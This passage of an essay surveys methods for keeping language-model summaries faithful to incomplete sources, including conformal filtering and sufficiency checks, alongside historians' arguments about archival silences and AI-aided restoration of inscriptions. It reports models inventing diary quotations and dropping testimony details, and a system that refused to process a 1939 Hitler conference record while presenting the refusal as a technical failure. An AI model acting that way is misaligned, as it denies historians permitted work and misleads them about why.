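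The system can still choose the wrong clip. If a visitor asks about a survivor's brother and the system plays an answer about a cousin, the visitor leaves with a false belief even though every word is authentic. The project also depends on interviewers guessing what people will want to ask. This work makes sense for testimony, where an invented sentence would be a serious wrong, but few people could prepare a family diary or a company's files this way.

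Requiring citations gives the model more freedom, because it may write its own sentences as long as each one cites a passage in the source. A program can then delete any sentence that has no citation or cites a passage that doesn't exist. This catches the Thursday sentence if the model leaves it uncited, but the model may cite Wednesday's entry for it instead. The system therefore also needs a way to check whether the cited passage supports the sentence.

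Developers often use an *entailment model* for this, a fairly small network that takes two texts and classifies the second as following from the first, contradicting it or neither. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, found that such models scored claims as well as or better than much larger language models with a small fraction of the computation, which makes it practical to check every claim. But Mohammadi's hand checks suggest that any checker will be weakest where a claim differs only slightly from the source, as when "I walk to work most days" becomes "she walks to work every day".

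A *placeholder* is a fixed entry for a gap, like the reason codes in medical records. A developer can require the model to fill in a form with one line for each day of the week, each holding either text with a citation or "no entry". The software enforces the format by blocking any token that would break it. The placeholder gives the model an easy way to withhold and shows the reader where the gap is. The form also makes omissions visible, because the model can't skip Thursday without leaving the form incomplete.

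Setiawan's experiment used such a form, with a field that had to contain either "answer" or "abstain". The basic prompt told the models to use only the passages and gave no advice about abstaining. Even so, when evidence was missing, the models answered less than 4% of the time in five of the six combinations of model and question set. The exception was Phi-4-mini on questions from a search engine, where it answered 26.7% of the time, and adding the instruction to abstain cut that to 1%. The form did not help against misleading passages, because software can require one of two entries but cannot determine which is right.

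### Checking the source before answering

In another design, a separate model checks whether the source contains enough information before the main model answers. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines a source as sufficient for a question if it supports some plausible answer. "Bob's mother was born in New York" is not sufficient for a question about Bob's birthplace, but it becomes sufficient if the source adds that his mother is Alice and that all of Alice's children were born in New York.

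The definition does not mention the correct answer, so a system can apply it to new questions. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro matched human labels on 93% of 115 difficult examples. But a source containing a plausible wrong answer also counts as sufficient, so Setiawan's misleading passages would pass.

The check is useful because supplying a source can make models less likely to abstain from answering. When Joren and colleagues gave models retrieved documents, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's abstention rate fell from 84.1% to 52%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's fell from 100% to 18.6%. Many of the new answers were right, but when the documents were insufficient, the models often gave wrong answers instead of abstaining.

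Joren and colleagues decided against blocking every answer when the source is insufficient, because leading models still answered 35–62% of such questions correctly, by drawing on their training, making a lucky guess or piecing together partial clues. They instead used a simple statistical model to predict which answers were wrong, based on the sufficiency label and the language model's own estimate of its confidence. A developer can then choose how much risk to accept. Among the questions that the system still answered, this method raised the share of correct answers by 2–10% for Gemini, GPT and Gemma models, though the sufficiency label added nothing for Gemma on questions that require several steps of reasoning.

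Their choice suits a search assistant, whose users want correct answers from any source, but the blunt rule is better for someone who wants to know what a diary contains.

The blunt rule also withholds too much when a source is partial. Joren and colleagues give each question a single label, so "What did she do this week?" would count as insufficient because the source doesn't cover Thursday, and the system would withhold all five days. To avoid this, it would have to split the question into days and check each one, much as Mohammadi scored each part separately.

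### Deleting doubtful claims

All these checks make mistakes, and none provides an expected error rate. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, proposed a method that does. It is a conformal method, like those that mark trustworthy pixels in enlarged photographs. The system starts with a full answer and deletes the least certain claims until it meets the user's target error rate, so the answer "backs off" to something less specific.

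The developer first has to calibrate the system:

1. Collect some questions like those that users will ask, and have the model answer them.
2. Split each answer into separate claims.
3. Give every claim a score for how likely it is to be right. The score can come from a language model, an entailment model or any other method.
4. Have people, or a reliable checker, label each claim as supported or unsupported.
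5. For each answer, find the lowest cut-off that would remove every unsupported claim. This is simply the highest score of any unsupported claim, since the system keeps only claims that score above the cut-off.
6. Sort these cut-offs from smallest to largest, and choose the one at position k.

For n calibration answers and an error allowance of α, the position is

k = ⌈(n + 1) × (1 − α)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 calibration answers and an allowance of 10%, k = 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the system uses the 90th smallest cut-off. For every new answer, it splits and scores the claims in the same way and deletes those at or below that value. It no longer needs any labels.

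The new answer also has a lowest safe cut-off, but nobody knows its value. If the new question comes from the same pool as the calibration questions, this value is equally likely to hold any of the 100 positions when all 100 values are ranked. It has a 90% chance of being no larger than the 90th smallest of the 99 known values, in which case the chosen cut-off removes every unsupported claim. This proof holds whatever the quality of the scores, though bad scores make the system delete more.

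The same formula shows why calibration data matter. With 99 answers and an allowance of 0.5%, k would be 100, but there are only 99 values to choose from, so the only safe policy is to delete everything.

Suppose that the 90th smallest cut-off is 0.80 and that the system has just summarized the diary. The scores here are invented.

| Claim in the summary | Score | Supported by the diary? | Result |
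|---|---|---|---|
| She had a tooth out on Monday | 0.95 | Yes | Kept |
| She walks to work every day | 0.86 | No, the diary has "most days" | Kept |
| Her sister came to supper on Friday | 0.74 | Yes | Deleted |
| She went to work on Thursday | 0.60 | No | Deleted |

The system removed the invented Thursday, but it also dropped a real event and kept a strengthened claim. This summary is one of the failures that the 10% allowance permits.

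In their experiments, Mohri and Hashimoto scored each claim by having GPT-4 answer the same question five more times and counting how many of those answers repeated the claim. This score works well for catching confused inventions, which vary from one answer to the next, but less well for the missing Thursday. If the model's prior strongly favours "went to work", most of the answers will repeat it, and the claim will score highly for the same reason that the model invented it. The guarantee still holds, because such claims in the calibration data raise the cut-off, but more true claims then fall below it.

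With these scores, the share of GPT-4's short biographies that contained no false claim rose from about 25% to about 80%, but the system deleted roughly half of the claims. It deleted a smaller share where GPT-4 was already more reliable. Factuality rose by about 15 percentage points for ordinary search questions, with a quarter of the claims deleted, and by a similar amount for mathematics problems, with a tenth deleted. Each test used only 50 questions.

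### What the guarantee does not cover

As with the enlarged photographs, the 90% is an average, so it can be much lower for some kinds of question if easier kinds make up the difference. The guarantee also depends on what the labels mean. Mohri and Hashimoto checked claims with Google, so their guarantee concerned truth. A developer who wants faithfulness has to label claims against the source, and the guarantee won't cover any strengthening that the labeller misses.

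The new questions must also resemble the calibration questions. Chen and colleagues calibrated a system on claims written by GPT-4 and used it on another model's answers. The share of fully correct answers sometimes fell below the target, especially in mathematics. It also fell sharply when they replaced some true claims with convincing false ones. Adding similar false claims to the calibration data brought the share back to the target but left many more answers empty.

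*Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) tested eight small models and found that developers can overstate a model's reliability if they change its settings between calibration and deployment. The settings tested were temperature, which controls how random the model's choices are, and the numerical precision of its parameters. A company that compresses its model to save money would therefore have to calibrate it again.

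Finally, the guarantee says nothing about usefulness, because an empty answer contains no unsupported claims and therefore counts as a success.

### How much content is lost

Rehman and Yeh (2026), in *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, applied conformal factuality control to systems that search for documents in several rounds before answering. With a 95% target, filtering raised the share of answers with no unsupported claims from 56–76% to 96–97%. But it kept only 4–31% of the claims and left 49–90% of the answers empty.

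A follow-up, *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers* (Rehman and Yeh, 2026), let the model decide when to search again and included the newer GPT-6 Luna. The table gives the results for a 95% target.

| Model | Question set | Answers not empty | Claims kept | Non-empty answers with full support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | HotpotQA (several documents needed) | 36% | 24% | 95% |
| GPT-6 Luna | Natural Questions (search queries) | 17% | 11% | 89% |
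| GPT-6 Luna | TriviaQA (trivia) | 51% | 43% | 96% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | HotpotQA | 39% | 27% | 93% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Natural Questions | 21% | 12% | 91% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | TriviaQA | 60% | 39% | 95% |

Out of 100 search queries to GPT-6 Luna, about 83 get no answer, 15 get a fully supported answer and 2 get an answer with an unsupported claim. The system meets its target because 98 of the 100 responses contain no unsupported claim, but most of those 98 are blank. Without the filter, about 65 of the 100 answers would have been fully supported, so the filter removes about 50 fully supported answers to avoid about 33 with unsupported claims.

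Part of this loss comes from the design of the tests. Rehman and Yeh calibrated on only 30 answers at a time, so for a 95% target the formula gives k = 30, which means the worst calibration answer sets the cut-off. Their scores also measured how similar a claim was to a retrieved passage, which is a crude guide to whether the passage supports it. More data and better scores should keep more content. The newer model did not help much, and on these three sets it gave slightly fewer non-empty answers than Llama.

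Deleting individual claims can also ruin an argument, because later steps may depend on them. In *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality*, Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues (2025) use a language model to map which claims depend on which, and keep a claim only if they also keep the claims that support it. On mathematics problems, they reached a 90% target while keeping at least 80% of the claims. This result is far better than Rehman and Yeh's, but the target was less demanding and the task was of a different kind.

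Emmenegger, Olausson and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling*, select whole answers instead of editing them. Their system generates 20 answers, multiplies the scores of the claims in each, and picks at random from a pool containing the answers that pass a calibrated cut-off and an explicit refusal. Compared with editing, this gives users complete, more detailed answers but more refusals. For biographies, a language model judge preferred heavily edited answers overall once refusals counted against the score. For mathematics, where half a solution is of little use, choosing whole answers worked better at high targets.

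Deletion also hides gaps in incomplete sources. After removing the Thursday sentence, the system joins the remaining claims into a smooth paragraph, so the relative still can't tell that an entry is missing. She also can't tell that her great-aunt's Friday supper was in the diary and the filter removed it. A developer can fix this by adding placeholders that distinguish "no entry in the diary" from "removed because the system was unsure".

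## The view that some silences should be left alone

Most people who hold the fourth view are historians and literary scholars. They think some gaps should stay open even when a model could guess their contents well, whereas people who use placeholders and filters assume that the harm comes from guessing wrong. The historians' and literary scholars' argument is older than language models. It grew out of work on slavery and genocide, where those who kept the records had often committed the crimes.

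### How silences enter history

In *Silencing the Past*, the Haitian historian Michel-Rolph Trouillot (1995) argues that every historical narrative is presented as true. A narrative can be true in every sentence and still mislead through what it leaves out. He distinguishes four moments at which silences enter the making of history. The table applies them to an imaginary textile mill like the one that employed Edith Marlow.

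| Moment | How a silence could enter at the mill |
|---|---|
| Making sources | The staff card has a line for birthplace but none for what a weaver thinks of her wages |
| Making archives | The owners keep their account books, and nobody keeps the union's minutes |
| Making narratives | A historian writes mainly about the owners, whose papers are easiest to find |
| Deciding what matters | The town celebrates the founder's centenary and ignores that of a strike |

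The moments overlap in practice, and Trouillot offers them only as tools for analysis. He uses them to explain why different silences need different remedies. To recover a forgotten colonel of the Haitian Revolution, a former slave, he only had to rearrange evidence already in the sources. Western historians had largely ignored the revolution as a whole, so he compared their accounts with the ideas of a time when such a revolution was "unthinkable". He had plenty of sources on Columbus, and he traced how rival groups had claimed the explorer. He did not fill any of these silences with invented content.

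Silences about what people thought are especially tempting to fill. Trouillot points out that a strike is a strike only if the workers think they are striking. If the mill's wage book shows every weaver absent on the same day, they may have walked out, or heavy snow may have kept them home. A model asked to explain the absences can easily produce a grievance and a list of demands, but it would be attributing reasons to the weavers when nobody recorded what their reasons were.

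### Two girls on the *Recovery*

*Venus in Two Acts* (Hartman, 2008) examines what the trial record of John Kimber, a slave-ship captain, contains about the two girls he was accused of murdering aboard the *Recovery*. At the trial, in June 1792, the ship's surgeon testified that Kimber had whipped one girl severely for several days. Kimber's lawyer asked whether there had also been a girl named Venus on board, and whether she had been in the same state. The surgeon confirmed only that she had been on board. According to the record, she had "the pox". The jury acquitted Kimber of the first murder, and then of the second because there was no further evidence for it. The trial produced nothing else about Venus, whose name came from her captors.

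Hartman had given Venus two sentences in an earlier book. She had wanted to write about a friendship between the girls, with Venus holding her dying friend and whispering comfort to her. She gave up the story because it went beyond the archive and was at odds with the violence of the ship, where the crew used torture to suppress grief. She also came to distrust her motive, which was to console herself. So she left them as she had found them: "Two girls, alone."

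Her reasons would hold even if the story were true. Girls on slave ships must sometimes have comforted each other, and a well-calibrated model might assign a fair probability to a friendship. But the story would have comforted the writer and her readers, and made the voyage seem less brutal than the record shows.

### Speculation and restraint

Hartman thought historians could still write about people like Venus. She calls her method *critical fabulation*, after *fabula*, narrative theory's term for the basic events of a story. Half of the method is speculation. The writer retells the recorded events in a different order and from conflicting points of view, and imagines what people might have done or said. Hartman uses the subjunctive for this, the grammatical mood of doubt and possibility. She also wants to weaken the authority of the official account by showing how much fiction ships' logs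 and trial transcripts already contain.

Hartman's method equally requires restraint, "the refusal to fill in the gaps and provide closure". She wants to give as full a picture of enslaved people's lives as possible while showing that a full picture is impossible. She does not claim to recover those lives or to give enslaved people a voice.

The essay describes the friendship in sentences built on "could have", as part of explaining why Hartman would not write it as history. Copying out the scene without that explanation would turn it back into the romance she rejected.

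Hartman is not satisfied with the result. She admits that looking for a lesson in the girl's life makes yet another demand on her. She also asks whether, by keeping to the rules of her profession, she had "sealed their fate", and leaves the question open.

### History as "vibe"

Language models speculate fluently, but often without restraint. *AI and The Future of Holocaust Research & Memory* (Lee, Ehrenreich and colleagues, 2026) presents short essays that followed a workshop at the University of Washington. In one essay, Todd Presner and his laboratory at the University of California, Los Angeles, summarize their research on what language models write about the Holocaust. The models often described well-documented events accurately, but they also left out important information unpredictably, avoided politically charged words and turned atrocities into stories with a hopeful moral. Presner's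 team uses the term *uncritical fabulation* for the way models reproduce stereotypes and oversimplify complex histories.

The team calls the result history as *vibe*, meaning text with the mood and authority of history but no basis in evidence. The makers of a film such as *Schindler's List* can explain and defend the choices that create its mood, whereas a model produces a mood from patterns in what other people have written. Such a model would readily supply a scene like the friendship that Hartman gave up, because it is a familiar way to make a terrible story bearable.

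Presner's team argues that when a model gets history right, its accuracy is "coincidental, not foundational". That is too strong for a model given a source, since Mohammadi's models mostly kept to their material once he told them to. The essay also gives no error rates. The team has begun a three-year study that will track answers from Claude, Grok, Gemini and ChatGPT over time. Brenner (2026) reports in *Team led by Todd Presner receives $308,000 grant* that the study will also test whether directing models to authoritative sources makes them more accurate.

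### Pictures of people nobody photographed

In another of Lee and colleagues' essays, the digital historian Jana Keck discusses museums and other heritage institutions that generate images where none survive. Some have used photographs of adult Holocaust survivors to produce pictures or videos of them as children, hoping to help young visitors feel empathy. Keck objects that the institutions rarely label the images clearly, and that a realistic image looks like a historical source.

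Much of the content also comes from the prior. Keck reports that image generators repeatedly make women implausibly young and fit them to Western standards of beauty. Asking for a face that looks "more Jewish" only adds another stereotype. More accurate generators might fix this, but they would not resolve her worry that merging photographs of Holocaust victims with millions of unrelated images may again strip the victims of their particular histories, as the Holocaust did when it reduced people to lists, numbers and photographs.

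Keck's answer to whether institutions should generate such images is "not with current tools and practices". For those that go ahead anyway, she recommends three principles:

1. Do not use diffusion models such as Midjourney to make images about the Holocaust.
2. Do not generate people or stages of life that left no historical record, unless the result is clearly marked as speculative.
3. Always label generated content unambiguously, and document the models, methods, data and partners behind it. The phrase "with the help of AI" is not enough.

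The second principle allows some gap-filling, so Keck's position overlaps with the case for marked reconstruction. She also accepts that fiction can help people understand history. As an alternative to generated images, she points to the artist Amy Kurzweil, who drew undocumented parts of the life of her grandfather, a Holocaust survivor. People don't mistake drawings for photographs, so drawings have some of the same advantage as blur in a restored image. But diffusion models can also imitate drawings, and Keck's first principle would rule those out too, even though her argument about realism doesn't apply to them. She doesn't name any projects, to avoid blaming anyone publicly, so readers can't check how often the labels are missing.

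Andrew Dean's essay in the same collection questions Dimensions in Testimony, even though the system plays only answers that survivors recorded. Dean thinks part of its appeal is the promise that the time after the last survivors will never arrive. (About 221,000 are still alive, with a median age of 87.) He takes up the historian Yosef Hayim Yerushalmi's question about what people should remember and what they can safely forget, and cites Yerushalmi's suggestion that the opposite of forgetting may be justice. Dean wonders whether it would be better to live with the past as history than to keep making it present, though he does not want anyone to forget the Holocaust.

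On this argument, the absence of the dead is a gap that technology should not try to close. No experiment could settle whether this is right, but the survivors who answered hundreds of questions presumably wanted visitors to keep asking.

### Silences that models create

Models also leave out things that a source contains. In 2025 the historian Jan Burzlaff asked ChatGPT to summarize five testimonies that Holocaust survivors had recorded in 1995. One came from Luisa D., who fled into the Polish forests in 1942, aged seven. ScienceBlog's *Why ChatGPT Can’t Handle Holocaust Stories* recounts how her mother cut her own finger with a stone and spread the blood on Luisa's lips to relieve her extreme thirst, an act that ChatGPT's summary left out.

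Students on Burzlaff's course praised ChatGPT for sorting testimonies into clear themes, such as "childhood in hiding". That theme fits many testimonies, but the mother's cut finger may occur in only one. In Scimex's *Chat GPT overlooks heartbreaking details of the Holocaust*, Burzlaff calls Holocaust testimony a "litmus test" because a tool that smooths over such extreme accounts will also distort subtler ones. But every summary must leave something out, and five testimonies are too few to show how often ChatGPT drops the most important detail.

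The arithmetic behind the missing Thursday can also explain why a summary leaves out a detail. Suppose the summary has room for one sentence about how the mother kept her daughter alive. In ordinary text, a sentence like "her mother shared what little they had" might be 10,000 times as likely (an invented figure) as one about blood on a child's lips. By Bayes' theorem, a model should divide those odds by the strength of the source's support for the unusual sentence.

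| What the source contains | Support for the unusual sentence | Odds of the ordinary sentence against the unusual one |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing on the subject | None (a factor of 1) | 10,000 to 1 |
| The unusual detail, which the model weighs lightly | A factor of 1,000 | 10 to 1 |
| The unusual detail, which the model weighs heavily | A factor of 1,000,000 | 1 to 100 |

A generative model fills a gap with likely content when the source has nothing on the subject, but it can also replace something the witness said if it gives that detail too little weight. The reader sees the same smooth sentence in both cases. Replacing the detail is avoidable, because a model that gives the source enough weight will keep it. Spens and Burgess's simulation of memory stored surprising details separately to prevent much the same loss.

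A model can also keep a fact and supply the wrong meaning. In *The gap between facts and understanding*, Burzlaff (2026) describes a seminar in which students watch a testimony on video and then compare it with an AI tool's reading of the transcript. One survivor spoke of a reunion with her brother inside Auschwitz, and the tool's reading was that it must have brought comfort. A student who had watched the video knew that the survivor had seen her brother being led to the gas chambers.

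Transcripts leave out gestures and most of what a pause conveys, so the tool had a less complete source than the students did. It could have reported that the transcript did not show what the reunion meant to her. The tool's attention to patterns was useful in another testimony, where it detected that a survivor kept repeating "no question about it" at moments of intense recall.

Omissions are harder to notice when there is no source to compare with the answer. In *The Presence of Absence* (2026), the historian Lorna Waddington reports asking four leading models in June 2025 to explain effective forest management. All four answers were detailed but left out Indigenous practices entirely. She repeated the prompt on a newer model in March 2026 and found the same omission. When she asked about it, each system produced an apology and the missing material, but no explanation for the omission.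 After a second challenge, one produced the plausible explanation that it had "defaulted to a conventional Western forestry framework". Waddington found such explanations no more reliable than the systems' other output.

Waddington argues that models inherit silences from their training data and do not create them, but her test suggests that they do both. The models left out Indigenous forestry, even though it is well documented in mainstream scholarship and they could describe it on request. In Trouillot's terms, this silence entered at the making of the narrative. Waddington tried only one prompt on a handful of models, but anyone can repeat the test.

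Waddington found another kind of silence when she uploaded a record of Hitler's conference with his military commanders in November 1939. The system identified the document's title and date, then stopped and displayed a message that it could not process the file. She describes this as "will not" disguised as "cannot". To a reader, the withheld material looks like a technical failure.

### Silences that people choose

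Sometimes the people concerned wanted the gap. *The Question of Recovery* (Helton, Leroy and colleagues, 2015) introduces research by Greg Childs on the Tailors' Conspiracy of 1798 in Bahia, Brazil. Colonial officials destroyed information about the black conspirators, some enslaved and some free. Childs interprets part of the remaining silence as the conspirators' own effort to stay out of the archive. A model that reconstructed their plans would do what they had tried to prevent. In the same collection, Lisa Lowe urges scholars to pause before filling gaps, because some pasts do not fit the ideas scholars find most familiar. Her caution also applies to language models, whose priors consist largely of what is familiar.

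A witness may also refuse to speak. Suppose a survivor says she will not talk about what happened to her sister. Her refusal is part of her testimony, so a faithful summary should include it. Adding that the subject was too painful would be unsupported, because she may have promised her sister never to tell.

As with the page cut from the diary, the omission may help a model guess the sister's story, and a correct guess would expose what the witness chose to keep to herself. But records do not always show a refusal. Hartman notes that if Venus had refused to speak, nobody would have recorded it.

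Communities restrict knowledge too. Some Aboriginal communities in Australia, for example, reserve certain stories, songs and designs for people of a particular gender or ceremonial standing, so an outsider's record of them should have gaps. A model that fills such a gap by describing a restricted ceremony breaks the restriction if the description is accurate, and attributes a falsehood to the community if it is invented. The presence of such material in a library or in training data does not show that the community agreed to share it, since ethnographers sometimes published it without permission. Some countries give individuals a legal right to have personal data erased, but that right was not designed to cover a community's stories or songs.

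Restrictions like these make it harder to correct Waddington's forestry answers. The models should have included Indigenous practices that are already openly documented. But a developer who collected as much Indigenous knowledge as possible could fix that omission while violating the restrictions.

### Whether leaving a gap repeats the injustice

In 1843 Amos Beman, a black minister in Connecticut, asked the dictionary-maker Noah Webster for information about African history. Webster replied that "there is no history and can be none". Helton and colleagues explain that generations of black scholars and collectors searched for that history partly to refute such claims, and that this work was inseparable from the struggle for equal rights. If Venus is silent because of what the slave traders did, a historian who leaves her silent may seem to be helping to silence her.

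Khalil Gibran Muhammad makes the objection on practical grounds. He argued that because schools and colleges were cutting slavery and civil rights from their courses, accessible black history had become more necessary. Vincent Brown worries instead that too much attention to what slavery destroyed can hide what enslaved people did, including how they mourned and resisted.

People who want to leave some silences alone can accept most of this, because recovering a history is different from inventing one. Brown's animated map of a revolt in Jamaica in 1760–61 follows fifteen hundred rebels over eighteen months. Trouillot found his colonel in sources that other historians had already used. In many cases, the record contains the answer. The AI Hallucinations Project's *Final White Paper* describes a collection of more than 150 false answers from AI models, mostly about the histories of marginalized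 communities, each paired with an archival source that has the accurate answer. The project chose these answers because they were wrong, so they don't show how often models err, but they do show that invented answers can obscure existing evidence.

An invented answer can also conceal the person it claims to describe. The historian Jordan Sand (2026), in *AI Is an Anti-Primary Source Machine*, asked three chatbots what a Japanese girl named Setsuko S. had written about Saipan in her wartime diary, which her family had printed privately and which is not online. DeepSeek replied that it knew of no verifiable sources. ChatGPT produced false quotations. Gemini described a typist whose pride and sense of duty gave way to disillusionment during the Battle of Saipan, and it presented a line that appears to come from a soldier's diary as the opening of hers.

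The real Setsuko was a 16-year-old student who had never been to Saipan. She had read in a newspaper about civilians killing themselves there, and she ended her entry by hoping to be as strong as the women who had died. Gemini replaced a girl repeating propaganda in the countryside with the kind of witness that English-language accounts of the battle would lead a reader to expect. Sand cautions against generalizing from one question, but a student who got that answer would have had no reason to look for the diary.

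A blank in a record at least lets people ask who left it. If a model gave every weaver on the mill's staff cards a plausible birthplace, readers couldn't tell which birthplaces the clerks had never recorded. Invented details can also weaken trust in the records that survive. Alexis Lerner, another contributor to Lee and colleagues' collection, warns that false details about the Holocaust could lead people to doubt genuine testimony.

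None of this helps much with Venus, because there may be no other source to find. A historian can leave the blank or write something openly speculative beside it, and people who otherwise share this view disagree about which is better. Hartman tries to do both by writing "could have", which works only if readers notice the words.

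## The view that gaps may be filled if the filling is bounded and marked

People who hold the fifth view think a guess about a gap can be worth having if the surviving evidence limits what the guess contains and readers can tell the guess from the record. Hartman marks guesses grammatically, with "could have", while conservators use paint and editors use punctuation.

### How conservators and editors mark what they add

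The Venice Charter (1964) is an international code for restoring monuments. Under Article 9, restoration "must stop at the point where conjecture begins", and restorers must study the monument's archaeology and history before and after the work. Any unavoidable addition beyond that point must look modern. Article 12 requires replacements for missing parts to fit in with the whole but remain distinguishable from the original. A mason who replaces a broken column can therefore copy the shape of its neighbours, but shouldn't make the new stone look old.

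Painting conservators often meet the same requirement with hatching: they fill areas where paint has flaked off with fine parallel lines of colour. From a distance the lines merge and the viewer sees a complete figure, but up close the repair is obvious. Cesare Brandi and his colleagues in Rome made this a systematic method, called *tratteggio*, in the 1940s. Blur in a restored photograph also shows where detail is missing, but it spoils the picture at every distance.

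Editors of ancient texts publish conjectures, which the Charter does not allow, but they mark each one. Under the usual conventions, square brackets enclose letters that have disappeared. Inside the brackets, a hyphen or dot stands for each letter the editor cannot restore. A dot under a letter means too little of it survives to identify it without the context.

The table shows this notation on a Greek phrase meaning "the people of Athens". Assael, Sommerschield and colleagues (2022) hid the first three letters of this phrase to illustrate their restoration model in *Restoring and attributing ancient texts using deep neural networks*. The damage to the *t* was added for this example.

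| State of the text | Greek | In Latin letters |
|---|---|---|
| Every letter is clear | δήμο το αθηναίων | dēmo to athēnaiōn |
| Three letters are lost | [---]ο το αθηναίων | [---]o to athēnaiōn |
| The editor supplies the lost letters | [δήμ]ο το αθηναίων | [dēm]o to athēnaiōn |
| The *t* is also doubtful | [δήμ]ο τ̣ο αθηναίων | [dēm]o ṭo athēnaiōn |

A reader who disagrees with the supplement can ignore it and still use the rest of the line. Editors use double square brackets for letters that were deliberately erased in antiquity. An editor of the diary could use single brackets to print "Thursday: [went to work]". But brackets alone don't show how likely the supplement is, or what else would fit.

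### Ranked guesses for damaged inscriptions

Assael and colleagues' model, Ithaca, supplies that information. They trained it on 78,608 Greek inscriptions to predict missing letters from the surviving ones. It restores a gap by first filling in the letter it predicts with the highest confidence, then the others in turn, keeping the 100 most promising versions at each step. The historian receives the 20 most probable restorations, ranked by probability.

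One Athenian decree has a gap of six letters in a word ending in -ία. Ithaca ranked συμμαχία ("alliance") first, which matches the accepted reading. The words for "assembly" and for a treaty between a state and a foreigner, both common in such decrees, ranked lower. Ithaca also highlights the parts of the text that most influenced a prediction. For "alliance", these included "Athenians" and "Thessalians", the two parties to the agreement, so a historian can see some of the evidence behind the guess.

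To measure accuracy, the researchers hid one to ten letters of undamaged text and compared the restorations with the original. They also gave the task to two graduate students of ancient history, who could search the training texts for similar wording.

| Who restored the text | First choice correct | Character error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Students alone | 25.3% | 59.6% |
| Ithaca alone | 61.8% | 26.3% |
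| Students with Ithaca's list of 20 | 71.7% | 18.3% |

The students averaged 50 restorations in two hours, or less than two and a half minutes each, so their score alone is weak evidence of what a specialist could achieve with more time. Assael and colleagues say that the experiment is not a direct comparison between historians and machines. The rise from 61.8% to 71.7% is better evidence for this view, because the students could beat Ithaca's first choice by about ten points only by sometimes rejecting it for something better. A system that printed a single answer would have given them less to choose from.

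Ithaca's list of 20 answers contained the right one in 78.3% of cases. In the other 21.7%, a historian who assumed that one of the 20 was correct would have been wrong.

### When nobody knows how long the gap is

The number of missing letters is evidence, because a gap of six letters rules out a five-letter word. Where a mason carved an inscription on a regular grid, editors can calculate that number by measuring the break. *Apollo Restore* (2026) points out that this is much harder with everyday papyri, because their flowing handwriting has no fixed spacing.

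Google DeepMind's *Aeneas transforms how historians connect the past* (2025) introduced a model for Latin inscriptions that can fill a gap without being told how many letters are missing. As *Text Restoration of Ancient Documents with Language Models* (2026) explains, the user types a hyphen for each missing letter, or a single # if the length is unknown. For gaps of up to ten letters, Aeneas includes the right restoration in its top 20 in 73% of cases. This falls to 58% when the length is unknown, since words of any length might fit and 20 guesses cover a smaller share of the possibilities.

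Models that work with tokens instead of single letters have a further problem, because a break in a papyrus can fall in the middle of a token. *Text Restoration of Ancient Documents with Language Models* describes a workaround for two such models, LaTa and PhilTa. The program widens the gap to the nearest token boundary on each side, which hides some surviving letters, and the model predicts the whole stretch. Predictions must match the hidden letters on the left, but on the right the program only gives a bonus for matching. A restoration could therefore overwrite legible letters on the right, which data-consistency methods for medical scans are designed to prevent.

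Apollo, a language model for ancient Greek that appeared in September 2026, estimates the length of a gap from its context. *Meet Apollo, the First AI That Reads Ancient Greek* (Buyukyildirim, 2026) lists its developers as the Austrian Academy of Sciences, Northeastern University and the companies Mistral and SAIL Reply. *Apollo Restore* reports the first AI-assisted restoration of a papyrus from Herculaneum, the town that Vesuvius buried in AD 79. Scholars have published less than a tenth of the more than one million known papyri, so a tool that needs no letter count could help with many texts. But when a model also infers the length of a gap, the source limits the guess less.

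Aeneas offers historians another kind of limit by searching more than 176,000 Latin inscriptions for ones that resemble the damaged text. A historian can look up these parallels, which she can't do with a probability. In a study with 23 historians and 60 inscriptions, Google DeepMind found that the historians did best with both the parallels and the predictions. According to Scimex's *AI could help us decipher fragmented ancient texts*, they found the suggested context useful in 90% of cases, and their confidence in key tasks rose by 44%. Their restorations also improved, which matters because confidence can rise without accuracy.

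Aeneas treats dates in a similar way. Historians disagree about when the emperor Augustus composed his account of his achievements, and Aeneas produced a spread of dates with a small peak around 10–1 BC and a larger one around AD 10–20. The peaks match the two main scholarly positions, so the spread shows a disagreement that a single date would have hidden. In Science News' *AI reveals new details about a famous Latin inscription*, Yannis Assael calls this "a new way of modeling historical uncertainty".

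### Missing events in little-known lives

Inscriptions often follow set formulas, so only a few words may fit a gap, but people's lives are harder to predict. *Confabulation* (2024) argued that some of the things language models invent could be useful. *Critical Confabulation*, which Peiqi Sui and three colleagues presented in 2026 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, applies this idea to people whom archives neglect. The name adapts Hartman's "critical fabulation". The researchers want models to suggest several possibilities, all consistent with the evidence, for scholars to consider.

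Their test, in which a model reconstructs one masked event in a person's timeline, works only if the model was not trained on text about that person. They used the Black Writing and Thought Collection, a digital archive of 20,686 documents dating from the early 1700s to modern times. It includes letters, speeches, interviews and trial transcripts. They call the texts unpublished in the paper's abstract, but acknowledge in their description of the collection that much of the material had already appeared in print.

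The researchers therefore compared the collection with the training data of OLMo-2, a family of language models whose developers make that data public:

1. They searched the training data for every sentence in the collection and discarded documents with 100 or more matches. This removed about a fifth of them.
2. They also discarded folktales, stories and documents in other languages than English.
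3. In what remained, they looked for people whose names appeared in at least three documents but fewer than 100 times in the training data.
4. They dropped people whom the documents mentioned only in passing, which left 156.

OpenAI's o3 model then turned the documents about each person into a timeline, usually of four to nine events, each described in one sentence. Three specialists in African American studies checked 30 of the timelines. They judged 98.3% of the events correct but found that only two-thirds of the timelines included the person's most significant events.

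To score a reconstruction, a separate network converts the original sentence and the model's sentence into lists of numbers, a and b, that represent their content. The score is the cosine of the angle between them:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Two lists that point in the same direction score 1. An undergraduate history student labelled pairs of sentences as similar or different, and the researchers set the pass mark at about 0.73, the value that best reproduced those labels.

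Every prompt gave the date of the masked event. The researchers tried a plain prompt and six prompts that other studies had linked to invention or creativity, each with and without a hint about the type of event, such as a job or a relationship. The table shows the share of events that three models reconstructed with the hint.

| What the prompt added | GPT-5-chat | OLMo-2-32B | OLMo-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
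| Nothing (plain prompt) | 55.5% | 48.4% | 38.5% |
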